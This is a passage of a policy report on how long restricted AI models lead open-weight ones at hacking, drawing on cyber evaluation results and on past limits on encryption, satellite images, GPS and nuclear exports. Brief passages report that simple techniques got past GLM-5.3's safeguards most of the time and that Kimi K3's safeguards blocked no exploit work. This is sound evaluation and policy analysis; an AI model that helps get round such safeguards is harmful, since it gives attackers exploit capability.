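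The open-weight models were cheaper to run, especially V4-Pro. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts at the network attack with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though repeated attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

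AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them. It also warned that the study covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different. AISI added that the study does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. If open models had kept following the old trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, and the restricted tier would have kept its lead until at least March 2027.

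### Kimi K3 and the dispute over testing

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and, according to TechInformed, later published its parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models on the network attack and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards the most serious outcome, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code.

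| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six for Mythos Preview. The averages probably understate the difference, because the later steps are longer and need more specialised knowledge, as TechInformed points out.

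The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3. It used a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026. Just months later, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve one, according to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But Kimi K3 solved none of Irregular's harder problems, which involve finding new flaws in real software.

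Some people who use open models for security work think such tests underrate them. Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens, so the 100-million-token limit may have stopped it before it reached its best result. The software around a model also matters. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison, the technology chief of the security company Semgrep, said that his company's test results varied more with that software than with the choice of model. In November, the company A Security tested seven models, each in the same system of four cooperating agents, by having them attack web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

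The A Security test included no Anthropic models, and it involved finding planted flaws, which is easier than writing exploits for a modern browser. Dennison himself said in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at exploits. Test scores can also overstate what open models can do. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular benchmarks, and Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open models keep up on key benchmarks but closed models handle varied work better. The lag is probably shorter than AISI measured for a skilled team that builds good tools around an open model, and longer for a novice who just types in requests.

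In another respect, the official comparisons understate how useful open models are to attackers. AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards, which an unvetted customer cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the exploit work. An attacker whom no lab would approve can therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger model that refuses such requests.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

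On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It let selected partners use the model first, so even an open-weight developer briefly restricted access to its model.

Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived" in the hands of malicious actors. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in the ExploitBench tests by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain the difference. By this measure,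 Mythos Preview's lead lasted just under five months, from 7 April to the end of August. In June, Anthropic had expected other companies to need another 6 to 12 months.

CAISI similarly estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Other results were less favourable to it:

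- Z.ai's own tests gave it 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 78.0%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so the near-tie in Anthropic's count of complete exploits probably hides a gap in partial progress.
- On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, calculated. That was before Mythos Preview.
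- Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, The Straits Times also reported. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

GLM-5.3 has probably come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but not at carrying out a whole attack. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the danger of open-weight competitors, though here it also had to admit that its head start was over. Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and that an altered version refused less while keeping most of its other abilities.

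At least one test, by the evaluation company Vals, has compared an open model directly with a current restricted one. In simulated attacks on corporate networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for the Daybreak model that OpenAI reserves for trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported that an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thought restrictions on closed models might work less well than their developers hoped.

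The strongest closed models have meanwhile improved. AISI built a better-defended simulated network with no planted route through it, and announced in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a few months older, had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats: the network had no human defenders, its software lacked recent patches, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

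### Distillation and leaks

Distillation can shorten the lag because copying an ability takes less work than developing it. A closed model's answers show how it breaks a problem into steps, which another developer would otherwise have to discover by expensive trial and error.

Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not comment. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs.

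If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 is some evidence that the restrictions slowed the copying of hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. One would expect this of a model trained on Fable's answers, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests.

Judging by GLM-5.3, this protection does not last long. Z.ai raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months, while the leading US labs were keeping exploit-writing from the public. Developers can teach this skill without copying another model, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. A White House memorandum in April said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that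 this was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of the earlier GLM-5.1.

A leak could end the lead time much sooner. The worst would be the theft of a restricted model's parameters, which would have the same effect as an open-weight release. Meta's LLaMA reached the public this way after a week. Leaked access, such as an approved user sharing an account, does less lasting damage because the lab can cut it off. But the risk grows as labs admit more defenders. If each approved organisation independently had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

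### Is five months long enough to fix software?

Members of Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The effect soon appeared in public records, where Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Defenders might have found many of these flaws without Mythos. The rise may partly reflect the extra searching that Anthropic's free credits paid for. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that even small open models could recognise many of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although the testers had shown them the relevant code, which makes the job far easier. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its advantage was clearer in judging how serious a flaw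 was and proving it was real, which saves experts' time.

Users are protected from a flaw only once they have installed the fix. Suppose a Glasswing member found a flaw six weeks after the launch and took four weeks to confirm and patch it. Its users would have had about ten weeks to install the patch before GLM-5.3 came out. Ten weeks is plenty for a web browser. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between Mozilla writing a security fix for its Firefox browser and releasing it, after which users only have to restart the program. But businesses typically take many weeks or months to deal with vulnerabilities in their systems.

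Critical infrastructure takes even longer to patch. jyn's *a year to fix security* explains that engineers may need physical access to the machines, or have to install a patch in stages to avoid an interruption. Fixes to newer software don't help a power company that runs an outdated version of Windows. Many of the power, water and healthcare organisations in Glasswing also had the least time to patch, because they joined only on 2 June, about 12 weeks before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's parameters.

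Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Within 48 hours it had built a working attack on each of six successive versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 per version. The team had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, and similar attacks on Chrome failed. Still, when models with such skills were restricted, people who were slow to install fixes faced few attackers who could do this cheaply. Now every published fix has to be delivered and installed before attackers can use it to build an attack.

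Five months was also close to the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best head start. GLM-5.3 arrived after about 20.

The lack of a disaster so far does not show how much the delay was worth. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's parameters in April, since little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. But by then defenders had been fixing software for nearly five months, so a calm September is weak evidence of what an open release in April would have done. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works. Nobody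 has shown how much of that wave came from open models.

### Restricting each new model in turn

A temporary restriction might be enough if labs repeat it with each new model. By the time an open model matches Mythos Preview, approved defenders would already have a better model, which they could use to find the flaws that the next open model will expose. AISI calls the interval before open models catch up "preparation time". For this approach to work, the interval only has to be longer than defenders take to fix the flaws.

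The lead over open-weight models has been shrinking in months, but not obviously in capability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the old rate, a model eight months ahead was twice as capable at hacking as the model behind it. At the newer rate, a model 5.5 months ahead is about 2.25 times as capable (2^(5.5/4.7)). Defenders may therefore have as large an advantage in skill as before, but improvements in AI don't make power companies install patches any faster, and they now have less time to do it.

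A short lead also weakens the labs' reasons to restrain one another. In the earlier example of two labs that take three months to match each other, restriction began to fail when the average wait for an outside supplier fell below 13 months. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the public access to exploit-writing in the weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Each still had a stronger model to protect, a factor the example leaves out.

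Repeating the restriction helps defenders less if the labs never give them access. These defenders benefit when a supplier with access fixes software they use, but they cannot check their own code with the restricted model, and attackers get an open equivalent on the same day they do. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not just a few users of closed models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that a US ban on Chinese models would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 after its break-in.

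Labs could partly answer this objection without giving up their lead. Once anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of exploit, refusing to help a small hospital's security team write one does little to hinder attackers. Anthropic already considered what other widely available models could find when it set its rule for vulnerability searches with Fable 5. A similar rule for exploits would let defenders outside the restricted tier get help with the kinds that open models can already write, while the newest capabilities stayed restricted.

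## Why did limits on encryption, satellite images and GPS give way?

The principle of foreign availability holds that an export limit no longer serves its purpose once foreign suppliers sell an equivalent, because buyers switch to them and only domestic companies lose business. The US Congress wrote this principle into export law in the 1970s. Encryption, satellite images and GPS show how the principle has worked in practice, since each came in a strong version for some users and a weak one for the rest.

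| Technology | Weak version | Strong version | When the limit gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 40-bit keys, for export | 128-bit keys, for North America | January 2000 |
| Satellite images | Detail down to 50 cm, for ordinary customers | Everything the satellite could see, for the US government | 2014, then 2020 to 2023 |
| GPS | Accurate to about 100 m, for civilians | Accurate to about 20 m, for the US military | May 2000 |

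### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, but each bit added to the key doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

Before 1996 the US government treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Netscape therefore offered the leading web browser in a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the controls served mainly to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some of their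 ability to eavesdrop in the long run and, like the AI labs today, were trying to gain time.

The 40-bit version soon stopped protecting its users. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, used about 120 computers to find the key to a session of Netscape's export browser in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

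Foreign companies used this weakness to win customers. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) collected their advertisements in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, warned that 40-bit encryption was not secure enough for most purposes. Its product WebSecure sent a browser's traffic through a small program that applied 128-bit encryption, so a bank's customers could get round the limit on their American browsers without replacing them. The German company Brokat offered to "top up" weak browsers in a similar way.

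Brokat's growth shows how much business companies can lose to a rival by withholding a feature. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking, according to a presidential advisory group whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprinted. Encryption made up at most 10% of its revenue. The company used strong encryption to attract banks, then sold them its other products. Anthropic could likewise lose other sales to a rival that serves the security teams Fable keeps blocking.

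Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods. The researchers counted products, not sales, and part of their funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the limits. In 1996 a joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that American software still dominated world markets. But it found that customers had no way to check how strong a product was, and sometimes chose a foreign one because the American one looked weaker. A foreign competitor could therefore take business from American companies without matching their technology.

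The government first loosened the limit for buyers it trusted. In late 1996 it allowed 56-bit keys if the manufacturer planned to add key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed any key length for banks in specified countries. That December the bureau extended this permission to insurers, foreign subsidiaries of American companies and several other groups. Key recovery meanwhile put customers off. The advisory group reported that foreign governments and competitors were telling buyers that every American product had a back door.

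In January 2000 the US government began letting companies export encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer after a technical review, except in seven countries it listed as supporters of terrorism, according to the Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). It still required reports after export and could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). That October it stopped treating government buyers differently in the European Union and eight other countries.

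Foreign competition affected this decision mostly through domestic politics. In December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list but exempted it from the usual foreign-availability procedure. President Clinton had decided that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable products were on sale abroad. Because of the exemption, companies couldn't get the limit lifted just by proving that foreign competitors sold the same thing, so they lobbied Congress.

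The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers the resulting bills and a series of court challenges. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved another. In May a federal appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing encryption code violated freedom of speech. The White House announced its new policy in September. Foreign products were the companies' best argument, but Congress and the courts probably influenced the timing more.

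Export-grade encryption left websites vulnerable long after the export limit had ended. Many websites went on supporting export-grade keys so that old browsers could connect, and most of their owners forgot about it. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the website used an export-grade key, which a bug made the browser accept. Breaking that key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, many of them American. In May another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys, which worked on about 8% of the million most popular sites. Browser makers fixed both quickly, and there is little public evidence that criminals used either.

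AI labs are unlikely to leave a similar problem behind, because they host their models and can retire an old version everywhere at once.

### Satellite images before 2020

American companies need a government licence to photograph the Earth from orbit. For years the licences barred them from selling images with detail finer than 50 cm to anyone but the US government. DigitalGlobe, the largest of them, had a satellite that captured detail as fine as 41 cm, and it had to blur the images it sold to other customers.

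DigitalGlobe asked for permission to sell sharper images in 2013, pointing to foreign competitors. The Commerce Department agreed in June 2014, allowing the company to sell images at about 40 cm resolution immediately and at 25 cm once its next satellite had been working for six months.

Competition explains only part of this change. Images from the French Pléiades system were already on sale at 50 cm, the American limit, but no competitor was selling optical images at 25 cm. American officials therefore acted before competitors overtook DigitalGlobe. The intelligence agencies had also changed their minds, and James Clapper, who led them, said in April 2014 that they supported the request. They had a commercial interest too, because the US government was DigitalGlobe's biggest customer and needed the company to stay healthy.

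Foreign companies overtook American ones in radar, which can produce images at night and through cloud. When NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, explained its new licensing rule in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), it reported that American radar companies could not sell images with detail finer than 50 cm, while some foreign competitors sold 24 cm. About 29 foreign imaging systems existed in 2006, and more than 250 others had since begun operating or were planned. The limits may have helped create the competition that made them pointless, since NOAA admitted that American rules had arguably driven some companies to set up abroad.

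Something similar may be happening in AI, where each refusal like those Hugging Face received gives defenders a reason to learn to use Chinese open-weight models.

NOAA also saw a problem with raising a limit each time a foreign company passed it, because under that policy American companies could never sell anything better than what foreign competitors already sold.

### How the 2020 licensing rule works

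In 2019, the government proposed sorting satellites by how much they endangered national security. Companies objected that nearly all satellites would count as high-risk, according to SpaceNews. The final rule instead sorts satellites by whether anyone else already offers comparable images. The Space Review called the rule a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

The procedure, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), has several steps:

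1. The company describes its satellite, including how sharp its images will be. It may add evidence that others already supply comparable ones.
2. Within a week of accepting the application as complete, the Commerce Department consults the Defense and State Departments and decides whether comparable images are available. "Available" means that people outside governments can obtain them readily and consistently. Images are comparable if a buyer could use one as a substitute for the other, considering their sharpness, how often the satellite passes over and other factors.
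3. Commerce puts the satellite in Tier 1 if comparable images are available from foreign sources, in Tier 2 if they are available only from other American licence holders, and in Tier 3 if nobody supplies them.
4. Tier 1 satellites get only basic conditions. In Tier 2, the government can also order a company to stop taking or selling certain images for a time, a power known as shutter control, and the company needs the owner's consent to take detailed pictures of another satellite. In Tier 3, the Defense and State Departments can add temporary conditions written for that satellite.
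5. A temporary condition lasts for up to a year, usually from when the satellite starts delivering images. Commerce can extend it twice, by a year each time. After that, it can continue only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asks.
6. When competitors catch up, Commerce can move the satellite to a lower tier, and the old conditions fall away.

Suppose an American company plans a radar satellite with a resolution of 20 cm, when the sharpest images on sale are 24 cm. The Commerce Department puts it in Tier 3, and the Defense Department asks that the company sell nothing sharper than 24 cm for the first year. If a second American company launches an equally good satellite, both move to Tier 2, which removes the 24 cm limit but keeps shutter control, the government's power to order them to stop. If a foreign company then starts selling 20 cm images, both can move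 to Tier 1, where the government no longer has that power.

The Commerce Department can't move a satellite back up to a stricter category unless the company asks for a licence change that requires it. Competition can therefore only loosen these limits. A domestic competitor has less effect than a foreign one, because the government can still give the same order to every American company. By the same reasoning, a restriction on AI models would be worth keeping while every lab with the capability was under the same rule, but not once a lab outside the rule offered that capability.

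The availability test doesn't depend on how dangerous the images are, because NOAA reasoned that limiting American companies can't prevent harm that foreign images will cause anyway. The temporary conditions on new capabilities are meant to give the government time to protect itself, for instance by changing how it operates, before foreign companies catch up. This closely resembles giving defenders a head start with a new AI model, except that the satellite rule sets an end date.

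If officials applied the same test to AI, they would first have to decide whether GLM-5.3 is a substitute for Mythos Preview. It probably is for writing exploits but not for carrying out whole attacks, so restrictions on these two capabilities would end at different times. A one-year condition would also outlast the lead closed models have recently had in hacking.

### What happened after the rule

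On 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect, NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions from Tier 3 licences, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). These included all those then in force on the most common type of commercial imaging radar. The Pentagon had been especially worried about radar satellites that could track targets on the ground, according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats* (2020).

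These conditions ended because they reached their expiry dates. Commerce had classified the satellites as Tier 3, which meant that nobody was yet selling comparable images at the time. The Secretary of Defense asked to keep a few conditions and must justify them again each year. An expiry date can therefore make officials justify a limit or drop it, as competition otherwise would.

Limits that depend on what competitors sell, but have no expiry date, can last much longer than they should because someone has to check the market and then act. US law forbids American companies to sell images of Israel that are sharper than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA kept that limit at 2 m until 2020, although far sharper images from the Pléiades satellites had been on sale for years.

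Companies may still withhold satellite images after a government loosens its rules. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, and in March the American companies Planet Labs and Vantor restricted images of the Middle East. Both said that no government had ordered it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet held back new images, first for four days and then for two weeks. Vantor limited who could order or buy images of places where American and allied forces were operating. The two companies restricted access in parallel, much as the AI labs have, although both also had federal contracts to protect.

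In April the US government asked satellite companies to withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet complied, releasing pictures only case by case, while Vantor said nobody had contacted it. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* described this as a request, which the government can make even to a company in Tier 1. Planet had resumed supplying images by July, but in November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a New York Times report of new pressure on the companies.

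Meanwhile, the Chinese company MizarVision was posting pictures of American aircraft and warships on social media. FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations* reported that Iran later attacked several of the sites shown in the pictures. In September, The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Iran had obtained images from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three American servicemen.

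Foreign availability suggests there was little point in asking Planet to withhold its images, but the government may have thought that American images were fresher or more detailed than Chinese ones, so that withholding them still hindered Iran. It may also have wanted to hide the effects of its strikes from the public, as the headline of Abdel-Ghani's article suggests. Either way, a limit can still affect people who have no good alternative. Similarly, an AI model's refusal to write exploits may stop a novice who has never run an open-weight model, even if it no longer stops a skilled criminal.

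### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) works by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. From 1990 the US military added timing errors to the signals for civilian users, so that their receivers misjudged the distances. Military receivers could remove the errors. Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000) explains that Selective Availability, as this was called, was meant to keep hostile forces from using the system.

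The military was among the first to have trouble with the error that Selective Availability added to civilian GPS signals. It had too few military receivers in the 1991 Gulf War, so many soldiers carried civilian ones, and it turned Selective Availability off for months.

Civilians used correction services to remove most of the error that the government added to GPS. A station at a known position can calculate the error in each satellite's signal. If a satellite seems 40 m farther away than it is, the station broadcasts that figure and nearby receivers subtract it. This worked well because the false clock signal affected every receiver in the area by nearly the same amount. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was running such stations along the coasts, so the government was paying to remove an error it had added itself. Ships using the service could find their position to within 10 m. Those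 still affected by the error were mostly people without the extra equipment, such as hikers and drivers.

In 1996 Clinton promised to end Selective Availability within ten years, and he ended it at midnight on 1 May 2000. The government expected civilian accuracy to improve from 100 m to 12 m for 95% of the time, according to Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000).

People immediately disagreed about Clinton's reasons. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected rumours that he wanted to undercut a planned European satellite system, divide officials at a radio conference in Istanbul, or help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign. The European explanation is plausible, because a better free signal would weaken the case for paying for another system. But Europe's system, Galileo, was still only a plan and offered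 no services until 2016. Russia's GLONASS already existed and had no deliberate error, but it had too few working satellites to cover the whole world continuously. American users therefore had no good foreign substitute in May 2000, and at most Clinton was trying to discourage a future one.

Commercial pressure at home was stronger. GPS had more than 4 million users, and the White House expected the market to double in three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion (*Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, 2000). In 1995, before Clinton made his promise, two expert reviews had recommended ending Selective Availability.

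The military also no longer needed to degrade the civilian signal for the whole world, because it had shown that it could block the signal in one region while leaving it alone elsewhere. AFP's *Clinton Okays More Accurate GPS Service* (2000) reported that Clinton credited scientific advances that allowed better civilian access without harming national security. Regional blocking and the correction services together are probably the main reason the limit ended when it did. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal.

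An AI lab can make a similar improvement by replacing a crude classifier with a more accurate one, even if it has no competitors.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The US government set all three limits, so an American company could not gain customers by dropping them before its domestic competitors did. A software company that wanted to export 128-bit encryption had to persuade officials, and it had every reason to join forces with its rivals in doing so. An AI lab can open its restricted tier by its own decision. This makes an unravelling possible, which could not have happened among American encryption companies in the 1990s. (Nuclear suppliers, who answer to different governments, are closer to the labs in this respect.)

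Governments were slow to give up limits that had stopped working. The United States kept restricting most exports of strong encryption for more than four years after Doligez broke a 40-bit key. Anthropic took only three months to start letting the public search for vulnerabilities with Fable. Labs can therefore drop restrictions sooner than governments did, including restrictions that are still useful.

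Labs can also watch how customers use their models. An encryption company could not tell what its customers were encrypting. GPS satellites only transmit, so the military could not know who was listening or cut off one hostile user, and had to degrade the signal for all civilians. Satellite image companies know who orders an image and of what place, but can't control copies afterwards. A lab can close a single account, so it can admit more people without admitting everyone. The encryption rules came closest to this kind of monitoring with key recovery, which customers disliked for much the same reason that some of Anthropic's customers dislike its 30-day data retention.

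The limits on encryption and GPS also burdened far more people than restricted access to AI models does. A 40-bit key endangered anyone abroad who banked online, and the GPS error affected every driver and hiker with a receiver. Makers of browsers and receivers could therefore lobby on behalf of millions of users. Few people need an AI model that can write exploits, so labs will probably face less pressure of this kind.

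Wider access to encryption had a security benefit that wider access to AI models that write exploits may lack. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, because it protects far more people than it helps to hide. American officials could therefore lift the limit on encryption and still believe they were making the country safer. An exploit protects people only if someone uses it to get a flaw fixed, and an attacker may use it first. A lab that opened its restricted tier because of competition would find it harder to believe it was making people safer while many of the flaws its model can exploit remained unpatched.

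## How have limits on nuclear exports and DNA synthesis fared among competing suppliers?

Suppliers of nuclear technology and synthetic DNA had to restrain themselves, knowing that a customer they refused could go to a competitor. No authority could impose limits on all the countries that sell nuclear technology, and for decades no government made DNA manufacturers check their orders. By contrast, the US government could impose its limits on encryption, satellite images and GPS on every American company at once.

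### West Germany's sale to Brazil

Two technologies, enrichment and reprocessing, can produce both reactor fuel and material for bombs. Enrichment increases the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Most reactors need a slight increase, while a weapon needs a much larger one. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and that plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb.

In the early 1970s the American company Westinghouse was building Brazil's first nuclear power station. Then, in May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States became warier of nuclear exports, and that year it stopped guaranteeing fuel for Brazil's next reactors. According to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*, Brazil concluded that it should be able to enrich uranium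 itself, and it looked for another partner because the United States would not let its companies sell enrichment or reprocessing plants.

On 27 June 1975, West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power stations in Brazil over 15 years, supply enrichment technology and train Brazilian staff. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts the deal's value at about DM 12 billion, which made it the largest single export in German history. The jet nozzle enrichment method was still experimental.

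The technology may not have been the only reason Germany won the order. Gall (1976) reported that five banks were lending $1 billion for the first two power stations at favourable rates, with the German government bearing all the risk. But American companies could not have matched the offer by cutting their prices, because they were not allowed to sell the technology Brazil wanted.

The United States had tried to stop the deal by asking Germany to delay it until the supplier countries could agree on a common policy. In March 1975 the German ambassador replied that his government had got the best terms it could from Brazil and was pessimistic about agreement among suppliers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*. That pessimism was convenient for Germany, but it was also reasonable, since France was negotiating sales of reprocessing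 plants at the time. In an assurance game, a supplier that expects its competitors to sell has little reason to hold back.

Germany argued that the deal was safe because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would permanently supervise everything Germany delivered. According to NPEC's *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, American officials feared that Brazil would copy the technology in a secret military plant. Brazil did run a secret enrichment programme, but with centrifuges that its navy developed, because the jet nozzle never worked on a commercial scale. Germany had loosened a restriction to win a huge order, but most of it never materialised, and only one of the eight power stations has ever produced electricity.

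### The London guidelines

In 1975, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union began meeting secretly in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The group later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Wilson Center traces the initiative to American worries that growing competition to sell reactors would help more countries build bombs.

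The group needed France, a major exporter that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. France's participation made the group possible but limited its rules to what every member would accept, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). At a meeting in 1977, for example, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed requiring buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites, including those they had built themselves. Most delegations agreed but France did not, according to a British file summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). The group did not adopt that condition until 1992.

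Fifteen governments approved the guidelines in September 1977, and the IAEA published them the following February as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). They set these main conditions for a sale:

- The buyer's government promises not to use the purchase for any nuclear explosive.
- The IAEA inspects what the buyer receives, and the buyer protects it against theft.
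- If the sale includes enrichment or reprocessing technology, inspections also cover plants that the buyer later builds with the same technology.
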